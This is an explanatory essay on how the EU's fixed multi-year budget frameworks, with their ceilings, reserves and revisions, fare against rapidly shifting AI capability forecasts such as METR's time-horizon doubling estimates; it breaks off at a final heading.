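# Fixed multi-year public budgets and fast-moving AI capability forecasts

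## How multi-year public budgets fix money in advance

A multi-year budget framework is a law or plan that sets spending limits for several years. Parliaments still vote on a budget each year, but within limits that they or their predecessors accepted earlier, often with a separate limit for each broad area such as farming, research or defence. Most rich countries budget this way, and the European Union does so for seven years at a time.

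Fixing money in advance assumes that planners know roughly what it will be needed for. They mostly do for pensions and roads, but artificial intelligence (AI) is harder to plan for. A capability forecast, meaning a dated prediction of what AI systems will be able to do, may be out of date within months, while the money stays allocated as planned. Governments have had this problem with spending plans, weapons purchases and laws. They have a few ways to cope, chiefly reserves, clauses that release money when some event occurs, scheduled reviews and staged payments.

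### Why governments budget for several years at a time

Brumby and Hemming (2013), in *Medium-Term Expenditure Frameworks*, argue that an annual view is too short for many public programmes because their costs and benefits are spread unevenly over many years. A shipyard will not hire welders for an order that may be cancelled next spring, and a university cannot honestly offer a four-year doctorate with one year of funding. Regions that build tram lines or waterworks with EU grants face the same problem. In *Council Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2020/2093* (2020), which sets out the EU's 2021–2027 framework, the Council of the EU explained that it chose seven years because medium-term investments need an "adequate level of predictability".

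The other reason is control over spending. Under Article 312 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (consolidated text, European Union, 2016), the Council, made up of member states' ministers, must adopt the framework unanimously, with the consent of a majority of all members of the European Parliament. Every annual budget must then comply with it. An executive that wants to double spending on a new technology in year three must find the money under the existing limits or ask those who agreed to the limits to change them.

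How firmly multi-year limits bind governments varies widely. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, surveyed its members in 2023 and found that 26 of the 36 that replied set spending limits for several years, nearly always three to five. Twenty of the 26 add a new final year every year, which lets them take new information into account annually. The other six wait until the whole period ends, as the EU does. Only 8 governments in the survey reported that their latest budget matched the limits from the year before, according to preliminary results (OECD, 2023). The IMF's *Strategic Budgeting* (2025) attributes such departures partly to a lack of technical skills and weak political interest. The EU's limits are among the most rigid because they are legally binding and cover an unusually long period.

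Some of the rigidity is deliberate. The OECD paper explains that governments with binding limits want to keep spending decisions separate from changes in the forecast. They base the limit on a realistic forecast, leave a little slack, and try not to change the limit in response to later news. This is sensible when the news is half a point of economic growth. But a limit designed to stay fixed through small news will tend to stay fixed through large news too, at least for a while, and large news is common in AI.

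### The terms

A *ceiling* is the legal maximum that a government may commit in a year or in a spending category. In December 2020, for example, the Council fixed the EU's ceiling for security and defence in 2027 at €2,263 million, in 2018 prices.

A *commitment* reserves money for a future bill, and a *payment* is the cash that settles it. EUbusiness, a news site, compares this to building a house, where the buyer makes the commitment by signing the contract and pays the builder as the work progresses. *The standard annual budget procedure*, a European Commission guide, states that a commitment entitles the recipient to payment only if the recipient meets certain conditions. Recipients can also lose the money by being slow. Under a rule in the European Commission's glossary (2019), a member state with a commitment from 2014 had to cover it with advances and claims by the end of 2017 or forfeit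 the rest. So a budget may look largely unspent in its third or fourth year and still have little free money, because most of the remaining cash is already committed.

The *margin* is the money left unallocated between planned spending and the ceiling. A *contingency reserve* is money set aside for needs that were unknown when the budget was adopted. In May 2023 the Commission proposed to draw on the EU's emergency aid reserve to deal with bird flu. The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, pointed out in *EU budget flexibility* (2025) that the €131 million of margin still free under the relevant heading would have covered the cost. The report puts the customary size of a reserve for routine deviations at 2 to 3 per cent of spending. The EU's margins and special reserves together started the current period at about 2.4 per cent. Disaster funds need a separate risk assessment,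 and for anything larger the usual advice is to change the budget itself.

A *trigger clause* is a rule that releases money or changes an obligation when a stated condition is met. For example, the EU raises its spending ceilings for research, health and a few other programmes to match the competition fines the Commission collected two years earlier, within a yearly floor and cap. Poland and Slovakia have triggers that call for progressively stronger corrections as public debt nears its limit. These triggers all depend on figures that an accountant can look up. A trigger tied to AI capabilities would first need agreement on how to measure them.

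A *review clause* requires a budget or law to be re-examined by a set date. The clause changes nothing by itself, and its timing matters. For example, EU law calls for the Brexit Adjustment Reserve, a fund for regions and businesses hurt by Britain's departure, to be evaluated by 30 June 2027. The auditors noted that this is long after the Commission's deadline for proposing the next framework and only six months before that framework begins.

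A *revision* is a formal change to a framework or law while it is in force. In February 2024 the Council revised the 2021–2027 framework, mainly to pay for long-term support to Ukraine, more than seven months after the Commission had requested the revision. An amending budget changes one year's budget but not the framework.

*Reallocation* moves approved money from one purpose to another; the Pentagon calls it reprogramming. In 2023 the EU took €260 million from its European Defence Fund to help pay for ammunition production. Reallocation always leaves less money for the original purpose, which is one reason officials often prefer to use reserves.

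*Staged funding* means paying in steps, with each step depending on the results of the one before. An agency might pay ten research teams for a year and then keep funding only the three whose prototypes work. It has promised the other seven nothing beyond the first year, whereas the house buyer owes the full price from the day of signing, even though they pay it in instalments.

### Ten years ahead

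According to the auditors, the design of a new EU framework typically begins around three years before the framework starts. Since the framework lasts seven years, planners are planning up to ten years ahead.

The next framework, for 2028 to 2034, shows how long the process takes. The 2020 law required the Commission to present a proposal before 1 July 2025. The Commission presented it on 16 July, with a total of €1.76 trillion in 2025 prices, according to the European Parliament's *Next long-term EU budget* (2026). National leaders failed to agree on a compromise in October 2026. In late November they discussed a smaller budget of €1.58 trillion, which the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, still found too high, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders weigh smaller long-term budget, Ukraine funding at Brussels summit* (2026). They plan to try again on 17 and 18 December, according to Europa Press'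 *Los líderes de la UE retomarán en diciembre la negociación del presupuesto* (2026). Even if they succeed, they will be fixing ceilings for 2034 eight years in advance, based on a proposal that will be more than nine years old by the end of that year.

A large enough shock can change the proposed amounts before the budget is adopted. In the previous round, the Commission made its proposal in 2018 and revised it in 2020, after the COVID-19 outbreak, and the Council adopted the law two weeks before the budget period began. After adoption, any revision again requires unanimity. If the governments fail to agree on a new framework in time, the treaty extends the ceilings from the old one's final year until they do. Deadlock over the budget due to start in 2028 would therefore extend limits set in 2020, apart from later amendments.

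Few other governments fix money so far in advance. In a four-year rolling framework, the most distant ceiling is about four years away, and planners can adjust it the following year. The United States sets overall ceilings for one budget at a time, though its defence purchases follow their own long planning cycle.

### Three kinds of commitment

A government can commit itself, in the everyday sense, in ways that have little to do with spending ceilings, and an unexpected development in AI affects each kind of commitment differently.

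A spending framework limits totals but leaves much of the detailed spending undecided. If AI turns out to matter more than planners thought, officials can use the margin left under the limits, reallocate money, or ask for a revision, but some of the money is hard to move. In the EU, around two thirds of the budget is allocated to member states in advance, and the Commission cannot easily shift that part.

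A procurement programme commits the state to buying a particular thing, such as an aircraft or a supercomputer, usually to a specification that officials wrote years before delivery. An unexpected development can make that specification wrong even if the budget is adequate. Stopping is expensive, since the state may owe compensation to contractors and has nothing to show for what it has already paid. Such projects also outlast budgets. The 2020 law has a separate article for two of them, the EU's space programme and the experimental fusion reactor ITER, and caps the EU's contribution to ITER at €5 billion for the seven years. The cap keeps an overrun from taking money from other programmes, but it does not help if the project itself has become a mistake.

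A mandate written into law obliges someone to do something, or to reach a target by a date, with or without money attached. The US Congress set one for unmanned military vehicles in October 2000, in its defence authorisation act for the 2001 fiscal year. Because a mandate is not a sum of money that can be spent or reallocated, it stays in force until legislators change it, even if the forecast behind it proves wrong. Legal obligations can also disrupt a multi-year budget from outside. The EU must pay interest on its pandemic-recovery borrowing at market rates. Interest costs were 27 per cent above plan in the 2023 budget and 57 per cent above it in 2024 because interest rates were misforecast, even though economists have long experience of forecasting them. The EU covered the difference with money meant for flexibility.

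### Two ways for a forecast to fail

Planners who underestimate or overestimate AI can face a capability surprise, an ability that arrives much earlier, much later or in a different form than they assumed. The consequences depend on the kind of budget commitment.

| | Planners underestimated AI | Planners overestimated AI |
|---|---|---|
| Spending framework | Ceilings leave too little room, or leave it under the wrong heading, and reserves drain early | Money sits idle until it lapses or someone reallocates it |
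| Procurement programme | The state takes delivery of something already outdated | The state pays for an ability that the supplier cannot deliver |
| Mandate in law | The law has no rule for the systems people actually use | The law demands something that nobody can yet build |

A single plan can set aside too little for some needs and too much for others, as the EU's current multi-year budget did in areas unrelated to AI. Its reserve for disasters and emergencies ran out every year until the 2024 revision, while the Brexit reserve and a fund for workers who had lost their jobs to globalisation went largely unused. Some of this was bad luck, since nobody budgeted for the war in Ukraine. But the auditors also found that the Commission had based the size of several of these funds on past use, without proper forecasting or simulation, and had proposed a significant increase for the globalisation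 fund while demand for it was falling.

A shortfall also becomes apparent sooner than a surplus. A reserve that runs out causes trouble within the year, as in 2022, when the EU had to cut the disaster aid it paid to member states. Unused money causes no such trouble and can sit idle until someone wants it for something else. Ten of the 27 member states never applied for the Brexit reserve. In early 2023, after an energy crisis had created another use for the money and an amendment to the law had allowed the transfer, 23 governments moved €2.1 billion out of it.

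## How far AI forecasts can drift within one budget period

A government that fixes a spending ceiling for 2034 now is implicitly making an assumption about AI eight years ahead. Nobody has yet shown that they can forecast AI accurately anywhere near that far ahead. Forecasters mostly extend a measured trend, predict scores on particular tests or ask experts for dates, and governments also commission scenarios. People using these methods have heavily revised their answers since 2023, sometimes within weeks.

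### How people forecast AI

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known trend line. It tracks each leading model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The usual time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. These horizons rise roughly exponentially with the models' release dates, so a single number, the doubling time, summarises the trend.

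A two-hour horizon does not mean that an AI can work alone for two hours or do whatever a person does in two hours. The tasks are mostly software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems whose solutions a computer can check, and the human testers start without the background an employee would have.

Other forecasters predict scores on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems. A benchmark stops measuring progress once AI models can solve nearly all its problems. The research institute Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of mathematics problems, in July 2025, when the best score was about 5 per cent. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, and Epoch had declared the tier saturated. Governments were still negotiating the EU's 2028–2034 budget at the time.

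Forecasts from expert surveys also shift. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined answers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A similar survey one year before had put that date 13 years later, a difference nearly as long as two EU budget frameworks.

Prediction markets show how widely opinions differ. In Manifold's market *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, traders at one point gave 18 per cent to a doubling time under three months, 5 per cent to one above seven months, and no more than 18 per cent to any half-month band in between.

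Official scenarios avoid being wrong by describing several futures. Britain's Government Office for Science wrote five for 2030 ahead of the country's AI Safety Summit in 2023, including one in which AI disappoints. Such scenarios are useful for testing a plan but give a finance ministry no number to budget on. Official reviews of the evidence go out of date quickly. The International AI Safety Report is an annual review backed by some 30 governments, and its team published an article in Transformer titled *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. By then, OpenAI had added safeguards to new models because it could not rule out that they would help someone make a biological weapon.

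### METR's latest estimate and how solid it is

When METR introduced its time-horizon measure in March 2025, it estimated a doubling time of around seven months for the years since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January update that increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, gave a similar long-run figure of 196 days. But it gave a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024.

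The newest estimate came on 20 November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the trend with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The doubling time is now about 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported from the news site The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

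Part of the apparent speed-up comes from a change in the test tasks. In January METR's new task set raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55 per cent and cut those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent. The models had not changed, but the estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

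Forecasts that extend the trend also depend on whether each doubling of the time horizon is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are nearly all equally difficult for an AI. The early step from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

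The other is how accurately the human times are known. In January's task set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In May 2026 it warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Faisal, the human times in the November set are also mostly estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation for the earlier data. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

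For a seven-year budget, an error in the forecast's slope matters far more than an error in its level, because a slope error compounds for the whole period. A 2.3-fold error in the level equals only a little over four months of progress at the latest rate.

### Hits and misses in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the most aggressive forecasts overestimated how fast AI would progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled seeing fairly compelling arguments for very rapid progress, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025, projected that the best score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, would reach 85 per cent by the end of August. Aaron Staley, commenting on the forum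 thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), pointed out that the actual best score was 75 per cent.

Early in 2026, forecasts began to miss in the other direction, underestimating progress. On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a range of roughly 15 to 40. She started from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of about five hours. Weeks later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. On 5 March, Cotra withdrew her forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) and guessed over 100 hours instead.

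Faisal reports a working week, about 40 hours, for November. That is at the very top of Cotra's January range but well below the March guess. The comparison is rough because the November task set is new, and the year has a few weeks left. Still, a careful forecaster seems to have guessed too low in January and may then have overcorrected in March.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exceeded another forecast in April. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post on the newsletter Forecasting AI Futures, uses an index that Epoch compiles from many benchmarks and estimates that the model gained about eight points on its predecessor in two months. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months, or more than eight with a different trend fit. The newsletter's previous article had speculated about the pace of development but "completely failed to anticipate this".

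By November, forecasters who had called *AI 2027* too fast had a harder case to make. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), capabilities at Anthropic are advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz puts this several months ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule. Outsiders cannot check the finding properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

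In the same month, Naam (2026) argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the *AI 2027* scenario was more than a hundred times too optimistic. Naam's figures for the length of task that AI completes with 80 per cent success in real work were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates from METR's trend were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively, and those from *AI 2027* were 111 and 114 times longer.

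Naam's figures need some care because he converted those models' scores on Epoch's index into time horizons instead of using METR's own measurements. He also acknowledges that the index may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies, and that staff may give AI some impossible tasks. Still, a thirtyfold gap is hard to explain away entirely. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, including the two that lead its index.

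These results are more consistent than they first appear. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. Reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, works best on such tasks. METR's November tests fit this pattern. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are improving on this kind of task too. By Faisal's account, Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model was clearly below it. But METR has too few of these tasks to estimate a rate of improvement.

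Forecasts for the same year can be too low for mathematics and too high for office work. If a budget refers only to "AI progress", readers can't tell which forecast it relies on.

### Seven years of doubling

These calculations show how far apart two steady rates end up over 84 months, the length of one EU budget framework. They are not predictions. The first two rows use round numbers and the last two use METR's estimates.

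| Doubling time | Doublings in 84 months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 12 | about 4,100-fold |
| 4 months | 21 | about 2.1 million-fold |
| 196.5 days (METR, since 2019) | 13.0 | about 8,300-fold |
| 3.6 months (METR, November 2026) | 23.3 | about 10.6 million-fold |

With the round numbers, the faster rate gives a final forecast 512 times as high as the slower rate does. With METR's estimates, it is about 1,300 times as high. Which rate to use depends largely on how many past years to count, and reasonable people disagree about that.

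Even a single estimate allows widely different forecasts. METR estimates that the length of tasks AI models can complete has doubled every 131 days since 2023, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. Extrapolated over seven years, the two ends of that interval give forecasts that differ by a factor of about 260.

The results also stop meaning much long before the seventh year. Starting from a 40-hour task, the slower METR rate leads to tasks of about 165 working years, and the faster one to about 210,000. Cotra doubts that the measure works even for tasks that take weeks, because people can break most long projects into shorter pieces. A model that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might then manage projects of almost any size, although Cotra thinks this probably will not fully work. If it did, further doublings past that point would be of little use to planners. The doublings would stop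 altogether if training or computing power hit a limit.

### A formula for the error

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) studied how forecast errors grow outside AI, using historical data on 53 technologies whose costs tend to fall exponentially. They modelled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it changes each year by a constant trend plus a random shock. They then made forecasts from past dates, using only the data available at the time, and compared them with what happened. Once rescaled, the errors for very different technologies followed the same distribution.

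In the simplest version each year's shock is independent of the others and has variance s². A forecaster estimates the trend from the past m years and extends it t years ahead. The variance of the error is then

s² × (t + t²/m)

The t inside the brackets comes from future shocks, which add s² to the variance each year. The t²/m comes from not knowing the true trend. An average of m noisy yearly changes has a variance of s²/m, and the forecast repeats the error in that average for t years, which multiplies its variance by t².

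With six years of data, the bracketed term in the variance is 4.5 for a forecast three years ahead and 26.7 for one ten years ahead. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it is about 2.4 times as large at ten years as at three. At four years, the usual length of a rolling framework, it is half as large as at ten. Beyond six years, uncertainty about the trend adds more to the variance than future shocks do, so re-estimating the trend regularly helps a long budget more than a short one.

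These errors are in logarithms, so the actual errors are larger than they look. If s were 0.5, a typical forecast would be off by a factor of about 2.9 at three years and about 13 at ten.

The forecaster also has to estimate s from the same few years, which adds further error. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) gives the benchmark correction, a multiplier of (m − 1)/(m − 3) on the squared error, measured against the estimated noise. With six years of data, the typical error is about 29 per cent larger. In the same study, forecasts based on cumulative production were only slightly better than forecasts based on time, and the two usually missed in the same direction.

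The formula probably understates the errors in AI forecasts. It assumes that the underlying trend stays constant, but METR's estimate of it has roughly halved in 20 months. If years of fast progress tend to follow one another, errors grow faster than the formula allows. If AI is now speeding up AI research, as METR's work at Anthropic suggests, the trend itself depends on how advanced the technology already is. Most of the 53 technologies also had costs that can be measured in money, whereas a time horizon depends on which tasks someone chooses.

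### Whether to forecast capability or adoption

Budget planners need to know what the state will have to pay for as a result of AI progress, and rarely need to know what the best model can do. People disagree about how closely the state's spending needs follow the best model's capabilities.

Those who track AI capability expect large effects to follow quickly, especially if AI speeds up its own development. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) uses Anthropic's definition of dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Cotra reads METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic has already passed this point. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz takes a similar view and sees no clear bottleneck, but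 allows that the estimates may be wrong.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take the opposing view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They do not dispute that AI is transformative or that its capabilities will keep growing fast, and they take the automation of AI research seriously. But they argue that people and organisations change slowly, and that the timing of AI's effects will depend more on this than on capability. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. They recommend reforming institutions and strengthening society's resilience, which they regard as the most neglected defence against AI risks.

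On the capability view, a seven-year allocation for AI looks like guesswork after the first few years. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, task length would grow about a thousandfold in three years. A government that believed this would avoid long contracts for specific AI systems, commit money a year or two at a time and leave much of the later years' money unallocated. It would also want the right to reopen the whole framework at short notice, because a surprise of this size could change tax revenue and defence needs as well as the research budget. If the government were wrong, money would sit idle, and universities and suppliers would be unable to plan.

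On the adoption view, the seven-year ceiling is less of a handicap, and for some spending it is an advantage. A tax office that wants to use AI well has to clean up its records, retrain its staff and perhaps get the law changed, all of which takes years and benefits from steady funding. Planners would watch what agencies do with AI and adjust the money at a scheduled review, without reacting to each new benchmark score. The danger is that a government could use slow adoption as an excuse not to revise a plan that has gone wrong.

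How soon a new AI capability has an effect depends largely on who has to change first. The tax office has to change a lot to benefit from AI, but a criminal can use it to find holes in the tax office's software without changing much. Money for cyber defence should therefore probably follow capability forecasts, even if money for public services follows adoption. AI research is somewhere in between, because the companies that build the models can reorganise around them faster than a ministry can.

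The figures that OpenAI and Google publish on their own staff's work are one way to test the disagreement. According to Faisal's account of Naam's analysis, the gap between those figures and the extrapolated ones has roughly tripled since June. If the gap keeps widening through 2027, the adoption view will look stronger. If real work starts to catch up with METR's trend, the EU's new ceilings could be out of date before the framework's first year ends.

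## The EU budget for 2021–2027: planned before generative AI

The European Commission published a strategy for AI in April 2018 and proposed the EU's current seven-year budget framework that May. Generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request, was still mostly a research topic. The Council adopted the framework in December 2020. When OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the framework's spending ceilings still applied for another five years.

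### The money for AI

The Commission wanted the EU to be "ahead of technological developments" in AI, and it expressed this ambition mainly as investment targets. According to the European Court of Auditors' *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024), the target for combined public and private investment was €20 billion over 2018–2020 and then €20 billion a year for a decade. The EU budget was to contribute €1.5 billion over the first three years and €1 billion a year from 2021 to 2027.

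In 2021 the Commission published a second plan, which put AI spending for the whole framework at €7 billion, well under 1 per cent of the budget. The money came through two programmes. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, pays for basic AI research and its applications. Digital Europe pays for things that companies and public bodies can use, such as supercomputers, shared data, libraries of algorithms and sites for testing AI products.

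The European Court of Auditors found that the investment targets did not specify what results the money should bring, and that nobody had settled how much each member state would contribute. The Commission also never updated the figures it set in 2018. Some governments adjusted faster. Germany set aside €3 billion for AI for 2019–2025 and added €2 billion in 2020. France announced €1.5 billion for 2018–2022, then another €1.5 billion in 2021 for the years to 2025.

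A target of this kind contains no forecast of AI capabilities, so a sudden advance in AI cannot show that it was wrong. If the planners had forecast that no AI would draft a usable business letter before 2027, they would have known by the end of 2022 that the plan needed review. The closest the EU came to a forecast was its 2022 goal of having 75 per cent of firms use AI by 2030, up from 8 per cent in 2021. But that is a target for adoption, and ChatGPT, if anything, made it easier to reach.

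The EU also fell behind its own modest plan. The Commission met its target for AI research in 2018–2020, but Horizon Europe's delayed start in 2021 then led the EU to underspend on AI by €600 million, according to Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024). That is more than half of one year's target. Digital Europe was also late, which delayed the testing sites and other AI facilities for small firms, and some of these were still not fully working when the auditors looked. So in the year ChatGPT appeared, part of the EU's difficulty was spending the AI money it already had.

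### The tools for unforeseen needs

EU officials can find money for a new need in several places. The simplest is the margin under a ceiling. Each budget heading, such as research and digital policy or security and defence, has its own margin each year, which officials can spend only under that heading.

Any margin left at the end of the year passes to the Single Margin Instrument, which lets the EU use it in later years and under other headings. Low spending in one policy area can therefore help to pay for higher spending in another. The instrument starts empty and holds only unused margins.

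The Flexibility Instrument adds a fixed amount above the ceilings each year for specific unforeseen spending. Unused money lapses after two further years, so the Commission tends to propose using the Flexibility Instrument before the Single Margin Instrument when some of its money is about to expire.

The EU also has thematic reserves above the ceilings, each tied to a particular kind of event, such as a natural disaster or Brexit.

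The table shows the European Court of Auditors' figures for the amounts at the start of the framework and how the EU used them up to 2024. All figures are in billions of euros at current prices.

| Tool | What it can pay for | At the start | Used 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margins | Anything under the same heading | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| Single Margin Instrument | Anything under any heading | None of its own | 0.9 |
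| Flexibility Instrument | Specific unforeseen spending | 7.2 | 4.0 |
| Solidarity and Emergency Aid Reserve | Disasters and humanitarian emergencies | 9.5 | 5.4 |
| Brexit Adjustment Reserve | Effects of Brexit, later also energy projects | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| European Globalisation Adjustment Fund | Workers who lose jobs in restructurings | 1.5 | 0.05 |

No thematic reserve covers unexpected developments in technology, so extra money for AI could come only from the first three tools, where it competed with every other unplanned need. There was some precedent for using these tools in this way. Between 2021 and 2024 the EU spent about €600 million of flexibility money on new programmes, including one under the Chips Act, its law to support semiconductor production. The rules do not define "unforeseen", so the Commission was able to treat a change in political priorities as an unforeseen event.

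The main problem was that the tools held little money and many other things needed it. Approval was not especially slow. In the cases that the European Court of Auditors sampled, an amending budget took about three months from the first internal request, and a transfer out of a thematic reserve took about two. Disaster aid took more than ten months because the Commission spent so long assessing applications. By METR's latest estimate, the length of task that AI can complete nearly doubles in about three months, so a budget authority that can act in that time is not badly placed.

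### Why there was so little room

In its 2018 proposal the Commission asked for unallocated margins of €24.8 billion over seven years, in 2018 prices, three and a half times the margins with which the previous framework began. After the COVID-19 outbreak it cut that request to €11.2 billion but raised its request for emergency aid from €600 million to €3 billion a year. Governments then cut both, adopting margins of €4.9 billion, 31 per cent below the starting level of the previous framework, and a combined €1.2 billion a year for disasters and emergencies.

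All the tools together came to €26 billion in 2018 prices, or 2.4 per cent of the framework, which is within the customary 2 to 3 per cent. The European Court of Auditors calculated that the margins, the part most like an ordinary reserve, were only 0.45 per cent. The auditors were less concerned than this figure might suggest, because margins tend to grow when programmes underspend and several programmes have their own emergency reserves, worth another €18.5 billion at current prices.

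The benchmark is a rough guide, because it comes from national budgets. When the auditors surveyed member states' representatives, 17 replied, and about half of them suggested a figure between 2.1 and 5 per cent. The European Parliament's budget committee wanted a substantial increase but named no number, and none of these answers was based on an estimate of what might go wrong.

The Commission based its proposal mostly on past use, without a forward-looking risk analysis. It had not analysed trends at all for margins. Its first proposal for disaster aid matched the previous framework, although its own scientists had projected more severe weather.

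Officials probably could not have predicted ChatGPT in 2018, even with better analysis. The auditors want the Commission to list the kinds of event a reserve should cover and estimate the likelihood and cost of each. This is reasonable for floods, which have a long record. For AI, officials would have to choose among forecasts that diverge a thousandfold over seven years, and could probably justify almost any reserve. Still, if they had tried, they would at least have noticed that no tool was meant for technology.

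The EU also used the money quickly. In the first three years it used 42 per cent of what it had set aside for seven, and the share reached about half once it had adopted the 2024 budget. Humanitarian emergencies and natural disasters took about half of the spending between 2021 and 2024. Governments emptied the disaster reserve every year. They also used up the margins under three headings (resilience, security and defence, and external action) year after year, mostly when they adopted the annual budget, which left little or nothing for surprises during the year.

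About a fifth of the spending from margins and the Single Margin Instrument topped up existing programmes, including Horizon Europe and Digital Europe, or paid for pilot projects, although no new need had arisen. The pilot projects alone took between €72 million and €107 million a year from the flexibility tools. The European Parliament proposes them annually, but the framework makes no provision for them, so officials fund them from whatever money is available. When the margins under some headings ran out in 2021, 2023 and 2024, the projects drew on the Flexibility Instrument, which is meant for unforeseen needs.

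The Commission defends having many tools and no fixed order for using them, saying this lets it choose the one that suits each case. The auditors think the system is too complex, as did 71 per cent of the member states' representatives who answered their survey. The auditors recommended a single pool for margins, open to all policy areas, and a single instrument for emergencies above the ceilings. A pool would suit AI better than the present arrangement, because nobody can predict whether an unexpected development in AI will affect the budget heading for research, defence or public administration.

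### The 2024 revision

In June 2023, less than seven months after the release of ChatGPT, the Commission proposed to revise the framework. This was the only time in the seven years that all 27 governments reopened the spending ceilings. Generative AI had just given them a reason to think about research spending, but the war in Ukraine, migration and rising interest costs were more pressing.

The Commission's proposal included €10 billion of new money for a proposed Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform (STEP), which would support digital technology, clean energy and biotechnology. AI was one of the eligible fields. Of the total, €5 billion was for the Innovation Fund, which supports low-carbon industry, and €3 billion was for InvestEU, which uses EU guarantees to attract private investors. The European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research, would get €1.5 billion, and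 a fund for start-ups would get the remaining €500 million.

National leaders agreed on the revision on 1 February 2024. The package came to €64.6 billion, of which €50 billion was for Ukraine, two thirds of it in loans. Most of the rest went to migration, border management and the EU's neighbours. The leaders kept only the defence item in STEP, €1.5 billion through the European Defence Fund, and dropped the other €8.5 billion. To help pay for the package, they took €2.1 billion from Horizon Europe.

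Fourteen months after ChatGPT's release, the EU revised its budget and cut civilian research funding, shrinking one of the two main programmes through which it funded AI. STEP survived largely as a label under which governments could direct existing regional funds towards the chosen technologies.

It is harder to call this a failure to respond to AI. Few governments were asking for a large public AI budget in 2023, and most of the €10 billion would have gone to other things. The EU had also just underspent by €600 million on AI research, so it could not easily claim that a lack of money was holding it back. But the case shows a weakness in relying on budget revisions when AI capabilities advance unexpectedly. Any revision needs unanimity, so member states strike a single bargain over everything that has gone wrong since the last one, and the most urgent needs win. In 2023, the argument for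 more computing power was based on what AI might do by 2027, and it had to compete with the immediate needs created by the war in Ukraine.

The procedure was also slow. Under the framework law, governments should adopt a revision before they start work on the first annual budget it affects. For the 2024 budget, that deadline fell in July 2023, a few weeks after the proposal, and they missed it. The European Court of Auditors pointed out that the framework has no mechanism other than a revision for an exceptional crisis.

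The revision enlarged the tools. It added to the Flexibility Instrument and to the disaster and emergency reserve, and cut the Brexit and globalisation funds, which had proved too big. These changes raised the total to about €28 billion, or 2.6 per cent of the framework, according to the European Court of Auditors. The revision also created a reserve for Ukraine and an instrument for the interest on the EU's pandemic borrowing. All the new thematic money was for needs that had already appeared.

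### AI factories

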